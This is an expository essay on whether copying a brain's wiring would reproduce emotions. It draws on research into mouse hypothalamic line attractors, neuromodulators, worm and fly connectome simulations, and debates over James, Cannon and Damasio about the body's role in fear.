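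The researchers simulated a network of 1,000 neurons, 200 of which formed the line group, to find out how fast the signals between neurons would have to be. For networks in which neurons only excite one another, they used the one-variable model's formula but replaced *w* with the largest eigenvalue of the table of connection strengths. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the connections multiply the activity pattern they strengthen most.

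The mice's time constants were between 50 and 200 seconds. Networks that used only glutamate, the main fast signal between neurons, could not hold activity for that long with realistic connections. Networks whose signals lasted about 20 seconds could, if they also had fast inhibition to keep the excitation from growing out of control. A possible explanation comes from the one-variable model, in which *w* has to be only 0.8 for activity to last 100 seconds if each signal lasts 20.

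This pointed to neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that act as slow neuromodulators. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues tested two of them, oxytocin and vasopressin, in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024). They used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for both in the oestrogen-receptor neurons of adult mice, then recorded from the same kind of neuron.

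The mice attacked less, their neurons stayed active for less time and the line attractor disappeared. Overall activity fell only slightly, and the neurons still responded to males, females and particular behaviours much as before. Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* adds that the mice still fought, but less vigorously. Nair (2025), in *The neural computation of internal affective states*, reports that the two peptides could evoke lasting responses from these neurons in tissue outside the animal.

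The mice were already adults, so the circuit had presumably formed its connections normally before the researchers disrupted the receptors. A map of those connections might have looked nearly the same before and after the disruption, even though the circuit could no longer stay in an aggressive state. The experiment doesn't show how much each peptide contributes, because the researchers disrupted both receptors together. It also doesn't rule out some contribution from fast excitation.

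Nobody has shown that the human hypothalamus has a line attractor for aggression, so any conclusion about a person is a guess based on mice. But suppose the woman in the garden has a circuit like this one, and a team copies its wiring and fast signals but leaves out the peptides. In the illustrative numbers, *w* would still be 0.9 but *τ* would be 0.1 seconds, so the simulated woman's anger would last about one second. If someone stepped on her foot, she might snap at them and then be pleasant again almost immediately.

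The team could easily miss the mistake in the hypothalamus if they compared the copy with her brain only by measuring average activity in each region or checking which neurons responded to what. To catch it, they would have to measure how long activity lasted after its cause had gone.

Slow chemistry also makes part of the job easier. If the brain held anger for 100 seconds with fast signals alone, the team would need to estimate the strength of the feedback to within a small fraction of one percent, and a scan of preserved tissue would be unlikely to give them that. With slow signals, an error of one percent would barely matter. So the team would have to include more kinds of process, but could probably afford to be less exact about the connections. (Whether the same is true of other neuromodulators across the brain is a wider question.)

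The copy would still need the woman's own connections, not just typical ones. In Vinograd and colleagues' mice, activity in the line group faded more slowly in animals with stronger connections within the group. The correlation was very strong, but it came from only eight animals. These inbred mice were almost genetically identical, so experience may explain the differences between them. The researchers suggest that the strength of these connections might explain why some mice are more aggressive. This is plausible, but they combined a result from mice that watched fights with the earlier result from mice that fought, and no one has yet measured connection strength, how slowly the activity fades, and aggressiveness in the same animals.

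### A line that comes and goes

Females have a line attractor in the same part of the hypothalamus, but theirs follows their readiness to mate. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded from 15 females during mating and again found one slow dimension. Its time constant averaged about 111 seconds, compared with about 25 seconds for the next slowest.

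Activity along the line rose with repeated contact from the male and peaked just before he ejaculated. When the researchers used light to put some males into a defensive state, the males stopped mating for one to five minutes, but the activity in the females stayed high.

Liu and colleagues followed four female mice through the oestrous cycle, the four or five days over which a female becomes receptive to males and then unreceptive again, and found the line only on receptive days. On those days, the longest time constant was nearly four times the second longest. On unreceptive days, the two were almost equal, and activity quickly left and returned to a single resting point instead of moving along a line. The neurons' average activity when a male tried to mount did not differ between receptive and unreceptive days.

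The line seems to depend on hormones. It disappeared after the researchers removed females' ovaries and came back when they injected oestrogen and progesterone. A separate experiment suggested that the line represents how receptive a female is, not only whether she is willing. Across 50 trials, activity along the line was higher when females accepted the male for more of the encounter, whereas the average activity of all the neurons was unrelated to how receptive the females were.

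The females' circuit depends on chemistry in a different way from the males'. The peptides seem to help hold the state from one moment to the next, while the hormones determine whether the line that holds it exists. The hormones' effect is also harder to separate from wiring. Earlier research found that oestrogen makes some neurons in this region grow more branches into another part of the hypothalamus when a female is receptive. A scan would capture such a circuit as it was on one day, and a copy that ran for weeks without changing hormones would keep it that way. The simulated woman might not recognise herself, though she might not notice anything wrong at first.

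Research on female fruit flies gives another reason not to infer too much from a wiring map. Chiu and colleagues (2023) used light to briefly activate aIPg neurons, and the flies stayed aggressive for minutes after the light went off. The fly's wiring map shows connections in both directions between aIPg neurons and pC1d, another type of neuron that promotes aggression. This looks like a loop that could keep the aggressive state going.

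But neither type of neuron stayed active after the light went off, and silencing pC1d did not significantly reduce the lasting aggression. Something else must have kept the flies aggressive, perhaps other neurons or a slow chemical change. Someone who had only the map would have had a sensible theory that was probably wrong. That would matter to a modeller deciding what to leave out of an emulation.

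### Is the mouse angry?

The male mouse's state has most of the features Anderson and Adolphs look for in an emotional state. It persists, and different intensities lead to different behaviour. It also generalises, at least modestly, since it carries over from one intruder to the next and arises from watching a fight as well as from joining one. The evidence for valence is more indirect. Experiments in which mice work for a chance to fight have linked neurons in this region to the motivation for fighting, so a male may seek out the state, at least when he expects to win.

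Nair and colleagues found the level of aggression in the combined activity of many cells, most of which also respond to other things, so the circuit doesn't need a special neuron for anger. When the same males met females, the region's activity formed another line that tracked mating, and fewer than a tenth of the contributing neurons belonged to both lines. How the neurons influence one another seems to matter more than any single cell, as a functionalist would hope. Software could reproduce this interaction if it included the slow influences as well as the fast ones.

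The equation alone is not enough, though. The simple fear program described earlier kept 99 percent of its number each second, which gives it a time constant of about 100 seconds, matching the mouse's. The program differs from the mouse in what its number is connected to. In the mouse, the smell and sight of another male raise the level of aggression, and different levels go with sniffing, mounting and biting. Winning a series of fights strengthens connections in the region and makes the mouse more aggressive afterwards. A program that reproduced all of those connections would be a much better candidate for having the mouse's emotional state, but it would also be an emulation of a good part of the mouse.

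The researchers make clear that they are speculating about whether the mouse feels angry. According to the Caltech account, similar states probably exist in people, who may consciously perceive them as anger, and the slow decline after a fight may correspond to the time someone takes to calm down. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, say more cautiously that such states "may contribute to emotional feelings in humans". LeDoux could agree with that, but Panksepp would have said that the activity in the hypothalamus was already part of the feeling.

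The closest evidence on whether such a state is felt comes from the patient who panicked when surgeons stimulated the ventromedial hypothalamus, because a person can report a feeling. The patient may have felt panic rather than anger because a neighbouring part of the same structure, which in mice contains neurons that maintain a defensive state, could easily have been affected by an electrode aimed at the other part. Both the patient and the head-fixed mice had a working cortex, which could have produced any feeling. Moving a mouse's state along the line shows that the state is real and that these neurons help to hold it, but not whether the mouse feels anything, since a mouse can't tell us.

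## Whether wiring and interaction rules are enough

Mice that lost their receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin could no longer stay in an aggressive state, although their wiring had probably changed very little. Premise 1 of the copying argument doesn't rely on wiring alone, since it also mentions interaction rules. But "interaction rules" could mean anything from a firing threshold to the spread of a hormone, and the more the phrase covers, the harder the copy is to build.

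### Three possible copies

Suppose a team has scanned the brain of the woman in the garden. If they kept only her connectome, the resulting copy of her brain's wiring would not do anything.

People who talk about uploading a connectome usually mean an electrical copy, which has the wiring plus standard rules for electrical signals, such as integrate-and-fire.

A chemical copy would add slower processes, such as the effects of neuromodulators and hormones, and plasticity, which is the strengthening, weakening, growth and loss of connections. It would also add glia, non-neuronal cells that help regulate the surrounding chemistry.

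| Copy | What the team includes | What might happen when the snake appears |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring copy | The connectome | Nothing, because the map doesn't run |
| Electrical copy | The connectome and rules for fast signals | She recoils, but is probably no more nervous a few seconds later than she was before |
| Chemical copy | All of that, with neuromodulators, hormones, glia and plasticity | She recoils, mistakes sticks for snakes for some minutes, and is wary of that bench next week |

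Researchers have already built a version of the electrical copy for a fly, which provides some evidence of how accurate such a copy can be. Evidence about what it leaves out comes mainly from studies of crabs and worms.

### A crab circuit that changes its rhythm

*From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) discusses what researchers need to know beyond a wiring diagram. One of its main examples is the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the animal's foregut. Biologists know how these neurons connect, and that the same connections can produce many rhythms. Depending on which neuromodulators reach the ganglion, a rhythm can speed up, slow down or stop, its neurons can fire at different points in the cycle, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to another.

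A neuromodulator can change how a neuron behaves without changing its connections, so a wiring diagram alone can't predict that behaviour. A neuron that was firing steadily may start to fire in bursts, or may stay active after a brief input that would previously have had no lasting effect. Bargmann and Marder also emphasise that nervous systems contain parallel circuits, so a map may show several routes to the same result without showing which one the animal is using.

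The vertebrate retina shares these features with the crab's stomach circuit, which suggests that they are widespread, and in *C. elegans* every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation. Fear also seems to need something similar. A minute after the woman sees the snake, her eyes and muscles have much the same connections as they had a minute before she saw it, yet a stick now makes her jump.

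### Many settings for one rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the same crab circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. They found that very different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable activity, so the circuit's output is weak evidence of its inner workings.

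This is partly good news for the team, because it suggests a circuit can work without every value being exactly right. But it also means they could match the woman's brain activity on an ordinary day using the wrong values, and find out only when something unusual happened. Later simulations also tested whether the circuit responded correctly to dopamine, and the versions that passed still differed widely.

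In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich criticised drawing conclusions about real crabs from a database of models. Their criticism seems reasonable, since a setting that works in a simulation may never occur in an animal. But it doesn't help the team much, because they would be working with simulations too.

Some errors also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* adds a neuromodulatory current to the same model. The rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the currents that flow through each neuron's own membrane. This is a problem for anyone relying on a scan, because a scan shows the synapses much better than the channels that carry those currents.

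### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

Biologists published the connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986 and have since mapped about ten more, so if wiring predicts neural activity well in any animal, it should in this one. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They held each worm still and used optogenetics to activate one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the others in its head.

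Tests on 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron changed the activity of the other reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

They compared the results with a simulation that used the connectome, estimates from gene activity of whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and standard assumptions about timing. Real responses tended to be larger when the simulation predicted large ones, but the overall match was poor. The simulation scored below 0 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time. Letting a computer choose the best strength and sign for every known connection improved the match, but it was still poor.

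Part of the explanation is that neurons also signal to each other without synapses. They release peptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in mutants that could not release these chemicals properly. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, sometimes in less than a second.

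Chemistry can reverse a connection's apparent effect. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

These results don't show that chemistry explains most of the mismatch. The connectome predicted signals in the mutants somewhat better than in normal worms, but still badly. The simulation must therefore have had other faults, and some of its assumptions about timing and strength were probably wrong. The worms were also unusually sluggish because of their added genes. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides need to drift only a short distance in a worm one millimetre long, so this kind of signalling may be slower or weaker in a larger brain.

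The most encouraging result for premise 1 is that the measured signals predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. Something about how the neurons interact accounts for much of what they do, but researchers had to measure it in living worms and could not read it from the wiring map.

### What wiring can predict in a fly

The fly results are much better for the electrical copy. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain and their 50 million synapses. Every neuron followed the same rule:

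*T dv/dt = g − (v − V)*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V* is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and *T* is a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A pulse raises the input *g* by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse it arrives through and lowers it by the same amount for each inhibitory one, and *g* fades within a few milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. With these values, a single pulse has to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, but several pulses in quick succession can do it through fewer.

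The 0.275 was the only value the researchers were free to adjust. They took the other electrical values from earlier work, the connections from the scan, and the signs from predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases.

When researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube became active in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it became active in only one run out of 100, so the actual wiring mattered. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had thought might attract flies to salt would instead suppress feeding, and experiments with real flies confirmed this.

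Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, and 91 percent were correct. That figure slightly overstates the model's success, because 106 of the predictions were about whether activating a given type of neuron would make a fly extend its feeding tube. Only 14 types did, so a model that always predicted no extension would have been right on 87 percent of these. Without these 106, the success rate was 84 percent, which is still impressive for such a simple rule.

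The model left out much that matters for emotion. It had no long-range peptides, no direct electrical junctions between cells and no internal state, and its neurons were silent unless something activated them. Real flies extend their feeding tube to sugar when they are hungry, but the simulated fly could not be hungry or full.

One of the model's failures seems to involve chemistry. Neurons of a type called Usnea strongly affect feeding in real flies, but the model did not predict this effect. The researchers suspected that these neurons worked through peptides, so they disrupted a gene that the cells need to process peptides. The flies then behaved much as they did when the researchers silenced the neurons altogether.

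It would also be hard for the model to hold a graded state like the mouse's aggression, because its slowest process takes only 20 milliseconds. By the one-variable formula for the mouse circuit, making activity last 100 seconds would require a feedback strength of 0.9998, which leaves even less room for error than the fast signals did in that example.

Researchers can sometimes work out the missing rules by training the model on a task. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* starts with the wiring of 64 cell types, treats the properties of the neurons and synapses as unknown, and adjusts them until the network can detect motion. The resulting model agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies.

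How this would work for fear is less clear. The team would have to decide in advance what fear is for and train the copy until it served that purpose. If the copy then acted frightened, its behavior would reflect the training more than the woman.

### Flies with bodies, and claims about mammals

In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on one that Shiu and colleagues had already published. The connection between brain and body was the new and most important part of the claim, but Eon had not released it, so outsiders could not check it.

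The available descriptions suggest that the body model produced much of the fly's behaviour. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) says that a few simulated neurons set the fly's turning, speed and feeding. The scan covered only the brain. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* says the company therefore could not trace the real motor neurons, so it linked the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model. The same article reports that the system reproduced behaviour with 91 percent accuracy, while Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95 percent. The 91 percent seems to come from Shiu and colleagues' predictions about the original model, which had no body, and that model scored about 95 percent on the 106 types of neuron.

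A simulated fly that walks is weak evidence of a working fly brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. The researchers built it as a warning and call it "biologically meaningless".

After researchers released a new wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, people began posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and one Reddit user worried that somebody was torturing them. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code where he could find it. Most of the demonstrations did not simulate the whole path from the fly's senses to its movements. The virtual fly that played the music game Beat Saber had been trained on a single track and made little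 use of visual input.

The published work on mammals is at a much earlier stage. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of mouse cortex whose connections an algorithm has filled in, and human-scale simulations built mainly to test whether computers can run them. By September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked 104 neurons from a human sample of similar size. The company Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly, but this would need a map that did not exist when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

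### Mandelbaum's argument

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks that what a connectome leaves out could be serious enough to undermine the whole project. His argument in *Everything and More* has roughly these steps:

1. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome at all. Hormones such as testosterone affect aggression, and the connectome doesn't include them either.
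2. Being calm or excited is a psychological state, so the connectome alone does not determine a person's psychological state.
3. A copy of the connectome may therefore lack valence.
4. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. A copy without valence might want nothing, and so do nothing on its own.
5. On many theories, a state is a belief only if it can combine with desires to produce action. A copy that wanted nothing might therefore have no beliefs.

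He adds a more speculative reason for the last step. Our beliefs matter to us, and evidence against them hurts. If that is part of believing something, a copy that could not be hurt in this way would have no beliefs.

The first two steps seem right, and they are enough to refute the view that wiring alone makes a mind. The third is weaker. If a brain's mood depends on chemistry as well as wiring, a copy of the wiring doesn't determine the mood, but a running copy could still have one. To run it, the team must choose thresholds and connection strengths, and those choices will suit some chemical conditions better than others. The review *Connectomes* calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". The electrical copy of the woman might be permanently calm or permanently on edge, which would be strange but wouldn't mean that it lacked valence.

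The fourth step depends on what "valence" means. If it means that a state makes the system tend to approach or avoid things, the simulated fly already has a little valence, because sugar promotes feeding and bitter tastes prevent it. If it means that the state feels good or bad, the argument also needs the claim that nothing can be motivated without feeling. Mandelbaum finds motivation without feeling hard to accept, but he says this only as what seems true and doesn't really argue for it. Someone who defines emotions by their causes and effects would reject the claim.

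He concludes that we face a choice. We could accept a biological theory of consciousness, on which experience depends on our particular neural machinery, so that software would lack it. Or we could remain functionalists and accept that some of the functions that matter are carried out below the level of whole neurons, perhaps far below. He claims only that the biological theory could still be true. But he thinks the functionalist option is almost as bad for brain emulation, which is attractive because it seems to let us copy a brain without modelling everything in it. If the copy had to be accurate down to the molecule, nobody could build one for a very long time.

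### Putting the chemistry into the rules

Nothing in the copying argument forbids the second choice, since an interaction rule can mention a chemical as easily as a voltage. Suppose that *c* is the concentration of a neuromodulator around a neuron, and that the modulator makes the neuron easier to fire:

*dc/dt = −c/T + release*

*threshold = 7 − kc*

In the first line, the modulator fades with a time constant *T* and builds up when other neurons release it. In the second, the neuron normally needs 7 millivolts of input to fire, and the modulator reduces this by *k* for each unit of concentration.

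Suppose a stick on the path provides 6 millivolts, which isn't enough to make the neuron fire on an ordinary walk. When the snake appears, enough modulator enters the fluid to lower the threshold to 5, so the stick now makes the neuron fire. If *T* is 60 seconds and no more modulator arrives, the threshold takes about 42 seconds to climb back to 6, and until then every similar stick will set the neuron off. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a copy could become jumpy and then calm down without any change in its wiring.

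The change is also small under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. The brain's state *x* now includes concentrations as well as voltages, and the function *f* must update both. This is functionalism below the level of the neuron, as Mandelbaum says, but only slightly below. The simulation doesn't need the position of every molecule, as long as the brain, like a laser, has scale separation at that level.

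It is unclear whether concentrations are detailed enough. If the way a signal spreads inside a cell also matters, the team would have to add that too, and perhaps something smaller after it. Each addition would make Mandelbaum's worry about cost more serious. But his argument gives no particular reason to think the additions would never end, and drugs that change mood are some evidence that fairly coarse chemical changes have large effects.

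Researchers have mapped some of this chemistry in the worm. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used gene activity to work out which neurons could signal to which through some peptides and through monoamines, a group of modulators that includes serotonin and dopamine. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines anatomy, gene activity and tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. The resulting network is dense, and biologists had hardly studied several of its most connected neurons. Both maps show which cells could influence each other, but not how strongly they do so at a given moment.

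### The price in data

There is a lot to measure even in a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report more than 300 neuropeptides, about 150 receptors for them, and 461 known pairs in which a peptide activates a receptor. Some peptides activate several receptors, and their effects last from seconds to hours.

Such information would be hard to obtain for a person but fairly easy to store. One number for each of 100 receptors in each of 86 billion neurons would come to 8.6 trillion numbers, which would fit on a few large hard drives. The images from a detailed scan of the same brain would take up at least 50 million times as much space.

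Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all existing connectomes, show very little about which receptors or channels a cell has. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve small details, while preserving labels on particular proteins. It could eventually show the team where many of the receptors are, but they would still have to work out what each receptor does in each type of cell.

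Recordings of living brains could fill some of the gaps, but no one has recorded every pulse from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in the worm, and most are too slow to catch individual pulses. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, roughly one percent of the brain. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the known modulators. Researchers also very rarely have both a recording and a wiring map from the same animal, which they would need to learn how wiring relates to activity.

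No one knows which of these details are necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues say the importance of gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators is still poorly understood. They propose to settle the question in worms, fish and flies. Researchers would measure as much as possible in the same animals, build emulations, and see which features they could leave out before the emulations went wrong. They could then use what they learned to infer how a larger brain works from its structure.

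This plan is sensible, but it has a weakness for studying emotion. A feature that doesn't affect how a worm crawls might greatly affect how long a person stays angry. The team would need to test the plan on an animal with lasting emotional states, and the mouse is probably the smallest mammal they could practically use.

### How to check a copy

Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers can test an emulation by comparing it with recordings of brain activity not used to build it, or by giving it a body and comparing its behaviour with the animal's. They also want tests of how it responds to deliberate interference, and they criticise the field's lack of agreed standards. When they scored existing models on ten aspects of realism, none did well on all ten.

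A model can pass either of the basic tests and still be wrong. The digital sphinx walked well with the wrong brain, and Prinz and colleagues' models produced the right activity with the wrong settings. An interference test is harder to pass by accident. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits that look identical can respond differently when disturbed, for example by injecting a current into one cell.

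Mandelbaum's point about drugs suggests a good way to test a copied brain. In people, ketamine cut short the lasting response to a puff of air in the eye but left the blink intact. The team could block the receptors that ketamine blocks in the copy of the woman's brain and repeat the experiment. If the copy still blinked but squinted less and said it minded the puffs less, its slow processes would probably be close to hers. A purely electrical copy, with a single standard rule for every synapse, would have no separate receptors to block.

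The team could run the same test with a sedative, a stress hormone or a night without sleep. Each test would check a different part of the chemistry, and a copy adjusted to behave well on ordinary days would be unlikely to pass them all.

The tests would have to compare the copy with this particular woman, because people respond differently to the same drug. The kind of scan that shows individual synapses destroys the brain, so the team can use it only after she dies. They would therefore have to give her the ketamine and record her response while she was still alive.

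## Whether a copied brain needs a body

Most ways of testing the woman's copy assume it has a body. It can't squint at a puff of air without eyelids or jump back from a snake without legs. During fear, the brain also speeds up the heart and receives signals back from it. The copying argument covers only the brain, so it may leave out something fear needs.

This objection has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, signals from the body help cause an emotion and affect how strong it is and how long it lasts. In the stronger version, those signals, or the brain's sensing of them, are part of the emotion itself. If only the weaker version is true, a brain without a body might be less afraid than usual. If the stronger version is true, a brain that senses no body has no fear at all, however active its amygdala is.

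### James and Lange

The best-known defence of the stronger claim is *What is an Emotion?* by the American psychologist William James (1884). James argued that seeing a bear changes the body directly, and that our feeling of those changes is the fear. This reverses the common-sense order, in which we meet a bear, are frightened and run.

James's main argument was a thought experiment in which a person terrified of a bear stops feeling the fast heartbeat, shallow breathing, trembling lips, weak legs and goose flesh. He thought nothing would remain except a cold judgement that the bear was dangerous. He also remembered fainting as a boy of seven or eight while stirring a bucket of horse's blood with a stick. He had felt only curiosity, so his body had evidently reacted without an emotion coming first.

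The memory is good evidence that the body can react first, but not that an emotion consists of that reaction. The thought experiment is weaker evidence. James admitted that some people disagreed about what would be left, and fear without a pounding heart may be hard to imagine simply because the two so often occur together.

William James limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, leaving aside quieter ones such as the pleasure of solving a problem. He called disembodied emotion inconceivable for creatures like us, though not impossible in principle. He expected that if he lost all feeling in his body, he would go on living in a purely intellectual way, without affections "harsh and tender alike". This is close to a prediction that a copied brain without a body would think but lack those affections.

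The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory a year later. He traced emotions to the blood vessels alone, and thought we would feel neither joy nor anger without the brain centre that controls those vessels.

### Cannon's objections

Cannon raised five objections to this theory, the first based on surgery. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cord and vagus nerves of dogs, which disconnected the brain from the heart, lungs, stomach and bowels. One of these dogs, a particularly emotional animal, still seemed as angry, joyful, disgusted or afraid as before. Cannon's own team removed the nerves that prepare a cat's organs for emergencies, and the cats still hissed, growled and raised a paw at a barking dog, although their fur no longer stood up.

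Cannon also observed that fear, rage, fever, cold and low blood sugar all produce much the same changes in the organs. If emotions were feelings of those changes, all these states should feel alike. He added that the organs have relatively few sensory nerves, and that surgeons had cut and even burned the gut of awake patients without causing discomfort.

His fourth objection was that the organs are too slow. The smooth muscle around them takes between a quarter of a second and nearly a second to start responding, and sweat glands take about three seconds. Yet people shown pictures of men and women often had an emotional reaction within 0.8 seconds.

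Finally, Cannon reported that when Gregorio Marañón injected people with adrenaline, the hormone that speeds the heart in an emergency, they noticed palpitations, trembling and tightness in the throat. Many said only that they felt "as if" they were afraid, or as if they were about to weep without knowing why. A smaller number had a real emotion, some of them only if Marañón had first talked to them about their sick children or dead parents.

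The surgery is weaker evidence against James's theory than it looks, because it shows only that the animals behaved emotionally, while his theory was about feeling. Cannon conceded that nobody could say whether the dogs felt anything. The argument from similar bodily changes works better against Lange, who relied only on blood vessels, than against James, who also counted the muscles, skin and breathing. Marañón's patients are harder to explain with James's theory, because most were calm even though they felt many of the bodily changes of fear.

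### One fright, from start to finish

Cannon's point about speed looks different when we follow a fright past the first second. The times below are approximate and vary between people.

| Time after the snake appears | What happens in the woman's body | What returns to her brain |
|---|---|---|
| Under half a second | She freezes, then her muscles tense to jump | Signals from muscles and joints, almost at once |
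| One to a few seconds | Nerves speed up her heart and her palms begin to sweat | Pressure sensors in her arteries signal each beat to the brainstem |
| Several seconds to a few minutes | Adrenaline from her adrenal glands reaches her heart through the blood and keeps it racing | More signals from the heart and lungs, partly through the vagus nerve |
| Several minutes to an hour or more | Cortisol, a stress hormone, rises, peaks after perhaps 20 to 30 minutes and slowly falls | Cortisol itself, which passes from the blood into the brain |

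Her heart can't be what starts the fear, because she has reacted to the snake before it speeds up. But it could easily help to keep the fear going. If her pounding heart makes her brain more alert, and her alert brain keeps her heart pounding, the two form a loop. By the time she mistakes a stick for a second snake, signals from her body have had plenty of time to reach her brain. (A glimpse of one snake might raise her cortisol very little. A longer ordeal would raise it more.)

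A copy without a body would have only the first half of this loop. Its hypothalamus would send out commands but receive no signals back from a body.

### Damasio's theory of feeling

Damasio holds a modern version of James's view. He uses "emotion" for the changes in the body and behaviour, and "feeling" for the brain's registration of the body's state. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he describes how signals from the heart, lungs and gut travel through the spinal cord and the vagus nerve to the brainstem, which uses them to map the organism's condition. The most basic feelings, such as hunger, thirst and pain, inform us about homeostasis, the regulation that keeps the body's temperature and chemistry within survivable limits.

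Damasio thinks consciousness comes from these feelings. The Marginalian's *I Feel, Therefore I Am* (2021) quotes him as writing that a theory of consciousness that relies only on the nervous system is "bound to fail". If he is right, a copy of the nervous system alone might not be conscious.

His evidence in the interview is that brainstem damage abolishes consciousness in a way that cortical damage does not. But the brainstem also keeps the cortex awake, so damaging it could abolish consciousness even if signals from the body contributed nothing. And a copy without a body would still have a brainstem, so it would differ from a patient with brainstem damage.

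In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio also proposed that the brain can sometimes bypass the body and change its map of the body directly, as though the heart had sped up when it hadn't. He doubted that the result would feel quite the same. Still, if a feeling depends on the map, and the map can change without a change in the body, a copied brain might have some feelings without a body.

### People who feel less of their bodies

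Spinal cord injuries allow a rough test of James's prediction about losing bodily feeling, because they block many of the signals between brain and body. A higher injury cuts the brain off from more of the body.

In a study published in 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, asked 25 men with spinal injuries to compare their feelings before and after they were injured. They reported less anger and fear, and those injured higher on the spine generally reported greater losses. One man said he still shouted and swore when he saw an injustice, because otherwise people would take advantage of him, but that it was now "a mental kind of anger". But many of the men said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily.

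In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues concluded instead that people don't need to sense their own arousal to have an emotion. They compared about twenty people with spinal injuries to other disabled people and to people with no disability. Those with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and some said their fear was stronger than before the injury. The researchers also found signs that people with less sensation from the body had somewhat weaker emotions.

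The two studies may disagree partly because of their methods. Hohmann had no comparison group, and his participants had to remember how angry they used to get, sometimes years earlier. People often become calmer with age anyway, and a man who has spent a long time in hospital may also meet fewer things that frighten or enrage him. Chwalisz and colleagues were able to account for some of this, but had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate effect.

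Neither study found the near-total loss of emotion that James predicted. But the studies did not fully test his prediction, because after a spinal injury the brain still receives signals from the face, from hormones in the blood and from the vagus nerve, which reaches the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord.

People with pure autonomic failure provide another test. In this rare disease, the nerves controlling the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands waste away. Patients can still sense their bodies, but their bodies no longer react much to a fright. Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan reported in 2001 that these patients had a subtle blunting of emotion. In 2004, Heims and colleagues found that such patients did about as well as healthy people on tests that included recognising other people's emotions and making decisions under risk.

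A weaker bodily response seems to make emotion somewhat weaker, at least in some people, but doesn't remove it. These patients had normal bodies for decades before they fell ill, and their brains may have learned to manage without the feedback. The woman's copy would also have her past, so the patients are quite a good guide to it in this respect.

### Mice with racing hearts

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, tested the loop in the other direction by speeding up the heart without frightening the animal. They used optogenetics on the heart muscle of mice instead of on neurons, delivering the gene for a light-sensitive protein with a virus. Each mouse wore a small vest with a light over its chest. The light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds.

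The mice didn't seem to mind this in itself, since they spent as much time in the half of a box where the light came on as in the other half. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two open ones, they avoided the open arms more than mice that wore the same vest but lacked the gene.

The researchers also trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water. The paced mice pressed as readily as the others when pressing was safe. When one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water, the mice without the gene kept pressing at about the same rate, but the paced mice slowed down and three of the eight stopped before the session ended. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, which is normal for a mouse, had no such effect in the maze.

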